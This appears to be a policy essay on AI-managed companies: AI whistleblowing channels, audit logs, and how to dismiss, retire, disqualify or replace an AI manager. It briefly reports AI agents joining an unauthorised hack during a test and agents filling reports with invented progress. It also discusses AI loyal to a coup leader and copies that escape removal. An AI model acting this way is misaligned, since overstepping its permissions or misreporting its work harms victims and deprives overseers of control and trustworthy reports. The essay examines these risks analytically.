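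Even a low error rate would overwhelm the people who receive the reports. Suppose AI staff at one company check 2,000 decisions a day and wrongly report one lawful decision in a thousand. They will send about 200 false reports in 100 days. If the company breaks the law once in that time, fewer than one report in 200 will be genuine. Ten thousand such companies would produce about 20,000 false reports a day. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in all of fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. It can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for rewards, but a ban would have little effect on AI staff that don't claim rewards.

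Anthropic now wants its models to refuse wrongdoing but not to report it on their own initiative. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that the company tries to train into Claude. Claude may refuse harmful requests even from Anthropic itself (eWeek, *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*). It should refuse openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector" (quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). But under the constitution, Claude should rule out unauthorised reports to outsiders for now, because its judgement is not yet reliable enough and society has no established way to handle such reports.

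This is a sensible choice for a developer, but it would leave a gap in the controls on Mill Lane. The AI would refuse to print the false labels, but Ruth or the owners could find another model that would print them, and no one would tell the food inspector.

### A channel for reports by AI

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing, provided that rules govern when and to whom. They point out that an AI agent answers to both the organisation that produced it and the people who use it. Their scheme concentrates on reports about the producer, because users usually know far less than the producer does. It works as follows:

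1. The agent sends its report through an authorised channel, not in ordinary conversation or by email to a newspaper.
2. The first report goes to the company's own compliance staff. An independent auditor and then a regulator come next, but the agent can go to them at once if the matter is urgent.
3. Somebody checks that the agent had legitimate access to the information, that it alleges serious wrongdoing, and that reliable evidence does not contradict it.
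4. A report that passes becomes a protected case. A pseudonym replaces the reporter's identity, and only designated investigators can look it up.
5. A disclosure of secrets that fails these tests counts as unauthorised.

The checks would remove some false alarms, although someone would still have to do them. The order of the reporting channels is a bigger problem for an AI-managed company. If the AI manager is the suspect and also runs compliance, the first report goes to the AI manager itself, so the agent would need to start with the independent auditor.

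Slavkovik and colleagues also treat the maker of an AI and the organisation that deploys it as one producer. At Mill Lane they are separate companies, and the agent would need a rule for which one it may report. Neither company has much reason to install the reporting channel, which costs money, reduces the producer's information advantage and could give attackers a way to extract secrets. A legislature would probably have to require it, and would have to decide whether laws that protect human whistleblowers also cover an engineer who builds software that reports on her behalf.

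### Copies of one model

A well-designed AI employee could refuse more reliably than a person because it has no mortgage to pay or pension to lose. But a company may fill every post with copies of it. If each of Ruth's six employees had an 80% chance of obeying, the chance that all six obeyed would be 26% if they decided independently, but 80% if they were copies that always decided alike. The chance of a report would fall from 47% to 10%. She could also reword a refused order and try again, and the employees would be no more suspicious than before unless the system remembered the refusal.

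Copies of the same AI model do not always decide alike, because they see different information and their answers vary. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The other 500 may have objected or may have had nothing to do, but no warning from them reached OpenAI in time. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

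Using a second AI to watch the first helps less if the two are closely related. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's safety tests, where most of the evaluators come from the same family of models and may agree because they share assumptions. Project Vend's two agents, Claudius and Seymour Cash, had the same problem. A company could reduce this problem by buying its manager and its monitor from different developers, although developers often train their models on similar data.

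### From coups to companies

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that rulers have always needed other people to seize or keep power, and fail when too many soldiers or officials refuse to carry out orders. In August 1991, for example, a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, and were loyal to one leader, that leader would no longer depend on people who might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers build AI to refuse to help with coups and test it for secret loyalties. Claude's constitution takes up the idea and asks the model to think of itself as one of the many hands a leader needs to carry out a coup.

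The argument is weaker for companies, because corporate crime needs fewer people and employees go along with a lot of wrongdoing. Wells Fargo, an American bank, dismissed about 5,300 staff over five years for opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Nobody had to order each false account, because thousands of employees cheated to meet their sales targets. A company is also subject to a state that can intervene, while a country has no such authority above it after a successful coup.

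Corporate misconduct depends more on secrecy than a coup does. A coup takes place in public, so a soldier who talks to the newspapers adds little. At Wells Fargo, more than thirty current and former employees described the pressure to the Los Angeles Times in 2013, almost three years before regulators fined the bank. The bank found enough people to open the accounts but could not keep them all quiet. An AI workforce would remove those witnesses, which would weaken the controls on most companies more than losing the occasional employee who refuses.

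### Logs in place of witnesses

Supporters of AI management can reply that its records would be better evidence than any witness. An agent can log every message and decision, as Delaware's draft requires, while a witness may forget, take a payment to keep silent or fear dismissal. Köbis and colleagues accept that giving orders to machines may leave more evidence than giving them to people.

A log is useful only if nobody can change it unnoticed. One common method is to give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If somebody later alters an old entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. The company also has to lodge copies with an outsider, because otherwise it could recalculate the whole chain. But this method cannot detect entries that were false when the agent wrote them, and HurumoAI's agents filled their reports with invented progress. It is safer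 to record payments, emails and orders directly than to rely on the agent's description of them.

Somebody must also own the log and have a reason to read it. At 2,000 decisions a day, Mill Lane's AI would make 730,000 a year. Slavkovik and colleagues note that an AI's producer can observe its internal workings, while its users see only how it behaves. A developer abroad might therefore hold the fullest record of why the bakery's AI kept selling the bread, and a British court could struggle to obtain it.

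Human informants help investigators understand a case as well as giving them documents. The SEC credits one with explaining complicated transactions between many entities, identifying the important witnesses and documents, and helping its staff draft subpoenas. An investigator with 730,000 entries and no informant to explain them could use another AI to search them, but would first need a reason to open the file, and that reason often comes from an employee.

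### Customers, suppliers, banks and auditors

For now, an AI-managed company deals with people outside it. Mill Lane's flour merchant might notice that the company has stopped buying nut-free ingredients, and the engineer who quoted £8,000 for the labelling machine knows that it misprints. Outsiders have exposed frauds that insiders kept quiet. Engineers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road and found far more pollution than the official tests had shown. Their results led Volkswagen to admit in 2015 that it had used software to cheat in those tests.

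But outsiders see only part of the business, and many have reasons to keep quiet about it. Banks handle a company's money, yet Dyck and colleagues studied 152 frauds and found none that a bank had exposed. They cite Coffee's explanation that banks had neither the duty nor the right to disclose a client's affairs while any reasonable doubt remained. An AI developer that noticed a crime in a customer's records would be in a similar position and, like an auditor, would risk losing the customer by reporting it.

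A legal duty can change this. In 2002 a new American standard gave auditors more responsibility for looking for fraud, and the share of frauds they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. Other changes at the time, including the collapse of Arthur Andersen, may explain part of the increase. A legislature that permits AI-managed companies could place a similar duty on their auditors, banks and AI suppliers, and protect those who report in good faith.

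The duty would work less well once those firms automated too. If Mill Lane's bank and auditor rented the same model as the bakery, its accounts could pass from one copy to another without any person reading them.

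## How a management comes to an end

If no bookkeeper, driver or auditor reports Ruth, she may mislead Mill Lane's board for years, but she will eventually retire or die. Before then, the board can dismiss her, a court can ban her from running companies, or the bakery can close. These endings remove a manager whether or not she feared them, so they might seem to work just as well on an AI that fears nothing.

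| Ending | Who can bring it about | How fast it works | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or retirement | Nobody has to decide on it | It may take decades | The company, its board and usually its policies |
| Dismissal | The board, or shareholders if the manager is a director | A day for an executive, some weeks for a British director | The company, and the manager's freedom to work elsewhere |
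| Disqualification | A court or regulator | Often years after the misconduct | The company, under other managers |
| Impeachment | A legislature, against public office-holders | Weeks to years | The office and the institution |
| Dissolution | Shareholders, or a court at the request of creditors or the state | Weeks to order, sometimes years to complete | The people and software behind the company, who can start another |

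### What the deaths of executives show

Boards are slow to dismiss chief executives. Lucian Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) found that large American companies fired about 2% of theirs a year. To explain such a low rate, Taylor had to assume that boards act as if replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of that amount to entrenchment, meaning the executive's hold over the board, rather than to any real cost.

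When such an executive dies suddenly, nobody has chosen the timing, so the change in share price shows what investors thought of him. If the shares rise, investors expect the company to do better without him. Bruce Johnson, Robert Magee and colleagues examined 53 cases in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (1985). On average the shares barely moved, but they tended to rise when the executive had founded the company and to fall when he had not.

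Later studies point to entrenchment as the reason. Myron Slovin and Marie Sushka (1993) found that after the deaths of executives who owned large blocks of their companies' shares, the shares gained value and more than half of the companies became takeover targets. Jesus Salas (2010) found the largest gains, averaging almost 7%, where the executive had served more than ten years and the shares had done badly in the three years before the death.

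Death removes good managers too. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide, in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), found that young Norwegian companies sold much less and were more likely to close after their founder died. All these studies measure business results, so they provide little evidence about whether the next manager obeyed the law. They do show that death sometimes removes a manager whom the board should have removed.

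A manager's policies may survive the manager's departure. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Economic growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, but they found no such effect in democracies, where other people and institutions had a share in policy. Companies, too, can stay much the same after a change at the top. John Stumpf left Wells Fargo in October 2016 over the false accounts, and a colleague of many years replaced him. Sixteen months later the Federal Reserve still thought the bank was so badly governed that it forbade the bank to grow, a limit it kept until June 2025.

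### When a developer retires a model

An AI manager does not age. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* imagines a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. At Mill Lane, such an AI would outlast all four neighbours.

So far, however, commercial models have not stayed in service for long. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026. OpenAI gave software developers access to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew that access in July. Human chief executives last longer. Steven Kaplan and Bernadette Minton, in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?* (2012), found that about one in six chief executives of large American companies left each year in the 2000s, which implies an average of about six years in the job.

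The developer decides when a model retires, usually because a newer one is better or cheaper to run. Anthropic promises its customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Mill Lane's shareholders could stop using their AI sooner, but they could not keep it in service after the developer withdrew it, or make the developer withdraw it from anyone else. As with retraining, a regulator that wanted a model retired for misconduct would need power over the developer.

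Retirement is also reversible. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within days, after they complained. No developer can retire a model that users have downloaded, and a founder who wants a permanent manager would choose one of those. Retirement is therefore weakest as a substitute for mortality in companies with entrenched founders, where the studies of sudden deaths suggest mortality matters most.

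### Whether a successor is a new management

When Anthropic moved its office shop to newer models, the manager was still called Claudius and ran the same business. Whether a new model amounts to new management depends on what caused the old model's mistakes. If Mill Lane told its AI to maximise profit, and the AI's stored notes wrongly record that the labels are fine, a new model will inherit both the instruction and the false note. But if the old model ignored a clear order to check the labels, a new one may follow it.

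The board could test whether replacing the model has changed the bakery's management by giving the old and new models the same records and the same past decisions. If the old model approves a misprinted label in 40 cases out of 50 and the new one does so in 38, the management is effectively the same. A fall to one in 50 would be a real change, provided the new model had not recognised the test.

In the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, companies that exposed their own fraud often did so after a change of management. A new chief executive has good reason to reveal her predecessor's losses early, before anyone can blame her for them. A successor model has no career to protect, so the owners would have to order a review of the old records, preferably by a model from another developer.

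### Dismissal and the right to dismiss

Mill Lane's board can dismiss Ruth today if it pays whatever her contract and employment law require. If she were also a director, shareholders with a simple majority could remove her from the board after 28 days' notice, whatever her contract said. She could put her case to them first. An AI has no employment contract and no tribunal to appeal to, so the owners could switch it off within minutes.

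American law does not always guarantee a company's owners the right to remove its managers. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, explains that under the uniform act on LLCs, a model statute for the states, a majority of the members can remove a manager at any time without giving a reason. But the founders can write a different rule into the operating agreement, and Delaware leaves the matter entirely to that agreement.

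Bayern shows how far founders could take this freedom. A founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. He then pays 20 of them a little more to promise always to vote no. That leaves at most 980 votes for a change, so the members can never replace the software.

Rhee proposes a federal rule that would always let a majority of the other managers, partners or members remove an AI manager, whatever the firm's agreement says. In the example above, 501 votes would be enough. Every firm with an AI manager would also have to register with the federal government, and a firm that lost its registration would have to stop using the AI. Rhee would keep AI managers out of corporations entirely, and out of any other firm that is publicly traded or very large. He suggests limits such as $10 billion in assets or 5,000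 employees.

The rule would help most where the owners want to act but the agreement prevents them. It would help less where the owners are 1,000 strangers who have never met and have no money at stake. The rule counts votes from any member that is not itself an AI, including companies. If one program controlled both a bakery and the LLC that owned it, the program would therefore control the only vote on its own removal. The safeguard would then be the federal registration, which an official could cancel without any member's help.

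### What a court would disqualify

A dismissed manager can go on to run another company unless he is disqualified. British courts can ban an unfit director from running companies for between two and 15 years, and a director who ignores the ban commits a crime. Disqualification tends to come late. An American regulator banned John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, from banking for life in January 2020, more than three years after he had left the bank.

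Banning a person from running companies keeps her judgement out of all of them. With an AI, the court would have to choose between banning the one agent and banning the whole model. Mill Lane could replace a banned agent with a copy in minutes, but a ban on the model might stop 10,000 other businesses that had done nothing wrong.

Aviation regulators face a similar choice between one aircraft and a whole type. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, authorities around the world grounded the type in March 2019 because they suspected the design. American regulators did not let it fly again until November 2020. An order of this kind against an AI model would remove the same bad judgement from thousands of companies at once, which no ban on a person can do. If the fault lay in one owner's instructions, the court should ban the owner instead.

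### Impeachment and office-holders nobody else can remove

Legislatures invented impeachment for people whom ordinary courts could not or would not try. In 1376 the English Commons accused Lord Latimer, the king's chamberlain, of profiting corruptly from royal finances. The judges served the king, so the Commons brought the case before the Lords. The king pardoned Latimer within months. In 1701 Parliament passed a law that stopped royal pardons from blocking impeachments.

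American impeachment separates removal from punishment. The Senate can only remove an official and bar him from future office, and the ordinary courts deal with any crime. By 2025 the Senate had convicted eight people, all federal judges, who serve for life and have no superior who can dismiss them. Harry Claiborne, a judge in Nevada, went to prison for tax offences in 1986 but remained a judge and drew his salary there until the Senate removed him that October.

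Software that controls a company without members would also have no fixed term and nobody above it. Most of what made impeachments famous would be pointless against it, because there would be no person to shame, question under oath or imprison. The power to remove it would still be useful where no owner can or will act.

A legislature would hardly need a trial to use that power, particularly one as slow as Hastings's. The Commons last impeached somebody in 1806, and impeachment fell out of use as ministers came to depend on the support of Parliament, which could force them out by a vote. A court or regulator with an ordinary power to order an AI manager's replacement would be quicker than impeachment and could hear expert evidence about the software.

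### What an order to replace an AI would need

The order would first have to reach the right people. The developer has the model, and a cloud company may run it. Mill Lane's own account contains the model's instructions and memory, and Mill Lane's bank keeps the list of those who may make payments. If the order were addressed only to the bakery, there might be nobody there to carry it out, so the court would also need power over the developer, the cloud company and the bank.

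Whoever removes an AI manager would also have to deal with any copies of it, and nobody can prove that a file has no duplicate. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips keep records that would let inspectors tell what the chips had been used for. But the scheme is meant to detect the training of very large models on thousands of chips, and a copy managing one bakery would use far too little computing to stand out.

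The law has never required proof that a dismissed manager no longer exists. After her dismissal, Ruth can still write orders for flour, but the merchant and the bank will ignore them. A court could remove an AI manager in the same way, by cancelling its passwords and payment rights and telling suppliers that it can no longer act for the company. This would not protect money that anyone with a secret key can spend, such as cryptocurrency. The court's appointee would have to move that money before the AI or a copy of it did.

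When a company's management is removed, someone else must also be able to run the business immediately. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, it had more than 1.5 million customers. Court-appointed administrators ran it for over a year until a rival took it over, and they could rely on staff who knew how it worked. An administrator at a company with no staff would have only its records. Regulators already make large banks write plans for their own collapse. They could likewise require an AI-managed company to deposit its contracts, licences and access codes with an outsider, and to rehearse a handover to people or to another developer's model.

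### Companies that leave before a state can dissolve them

If no one can replace the manager, a state can try to dissolve the company. LoPucki doubts that any single state could do so, because only the state that chartered a company can dissolve it, and a company can move its charter elsewhere. It can sell everything to a new company in another jurisdiction and then dissolve itself, which may leave no public record. It can also merge into a foreign company, or convert into one by filing papers. Delaware and Nevada let a company from abroad register with them while it continues to exist at home, so it already has a legal existence in America if its home country turns hostile.

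None of these steps requires the company to move a shop, a server or a worker. LoPucki checked the law in eight places, among them the Cayman Islands, Germany, India and the United Kingdom. Six let companies move their legal home both in and out by at least one method, while China and Japan offered none. He concludes that rules against software-controlled companies would fail until nearly every jurisdiction had adopted them. Governments that earn money from company charters have little wish to adopt such rules first.

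The case of the National Rifle Association, the American gun-rights group, shows that it is harder for an organisation to leave a state that has already sued it. New York chartered the association in 1871, and the state's attorney general sued in 2020 to dissolve it over its leaders' misuse of money. In January 2021 the association filed for bankruptcy in Texas and announced that it would become a Texas organisation. The judge dismissed the bankruptcy case that May, finding that the association had filed it to escape New York's regulators.

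New York sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, but in 2022 a judge ruled that out, partly because milder remedies were available. After a trial, he barred the association's former head, Wayne LaPierre, from paid office there for ten years. A court could not remedy misconduct by barring a person from office if the company were run by an AI with no human in charge. Unless the law let the court order a replacement, it would have to close the company or leave the AI in place.

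### Bayern's reply

Bayern relies on the state's power to sue or dissolve a company without members. In his 2019 essay, he puts off the question of how dangerous such companies would be. In *Autonomous organizations*, Bayern (2021) argues that they are less frightening than they sound and would allow useful new kinds of dealings.

Bayern also asks what dissolving a harmless LLC would achieve. In his example, an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours discover who owns it. The seller has been paid and nobody has suffered a loss, so Bayern sees no just reason to undo the sale. He thinks the law should respond to the harm a company does, whoever or whatever runs it.

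That is a good answer for the house, but less so for a company that does serious harm, because dissolution is slow by Bayern's own account. It only begins a period of winding up, in which the company collects its debts, sells its property and pays its creditors. This can last for years, and Bayern argues that an algorithm could remain in control throughout. British law avoids this problem when a court orders a company into liquidation, because an official takes over and the directors lose their powers. American states could copy that rule for AI-managed companies.

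Bayern and his critic LoPucki largely agree that these companies would be hard to find. Operating agreements are private, so outsiders would rarely learn that one had put software in charge. A founder could also invent a member. Bayern thinks the law probably couldn't stop this and takes it as a reason to accept such companies, while LoPucki sees the secrecy as part of the danger.

### Finding out who controls a company

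LoPucki tested Delaware's checks by forming BA 230 Corporation with a certificate stating that it had no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware's rule that directors must be human did not apply, because the company had no directors. The state accepted his fee and an annual report that named no directors, and it still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017.

Firms that set up companies for a fee were not much stricter. LoPucki cites a study in which a team led by the political scientist J.C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 such firms in 181 countries. Almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents.

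The usual remedy is a register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control each company. LoPucki explains that a company controlled by software would then have to admit it or falsely name a human. Lying would be risky, since most front men confess when the police confront them, according to investigators. Even a false entry would give the authorities a person to question.

LoPucki did not expect Congress to create a register, and quoted an estimate that an earlier bill had a 1% chance of passing. But the Corporate Transparency Act became law in January 2021, and from January 2024 it required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report. In March 2025, after a series of lawsuits, it exempted every company formed in the United States, so a Delaware LLC controlled by software would not have had to file.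 Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to report, and they could leave out any American owners.

By contrast, Britain has had a public register of the people who control companies since 2016, and in November 2025 it began requiring those people and company directors to prove their identity. Britain and Switzerland both forbid companies to own each other in a circle, so Bayern's pair of LLCs would not work in either country.

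### Bank accounts and computing power

Banks can check a company wherever it is chartered. Since 2018 American banks have had to ask a company opening an account for the names of anyone who owns 25% or more of it, and of one person with significant responsibility for managing it. Bayern's two LLCs could not truthfully name anybody. LoPucki added that a government can seize whatever a foreign company owns within its borders, and that American states can generally bar such a company from doing local business. He also wanted countries to trace international payments automatically as they happen, which would require new treaties.

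Computing suppliers could make similar checks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, mainly to deal with hackers and with foreign developers training powerful models. A rule covering all customers could help a court cut off computing to an AI manager it had ordered a company to replace.

These measures work much better on some businesses than on others. If Mill Lane's AI moved the company's charter to Nevada overnight, the ovens would still be in Mill Lane, and the food inspector could still close the kitchen. A business that sells only online, keeps its money in cryptocurrency and runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no such premises for an inspector to close. Investigators would have to find the computers, or the people who sell the business electricity and internet access, and might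 have to do so again for each copy of the model.
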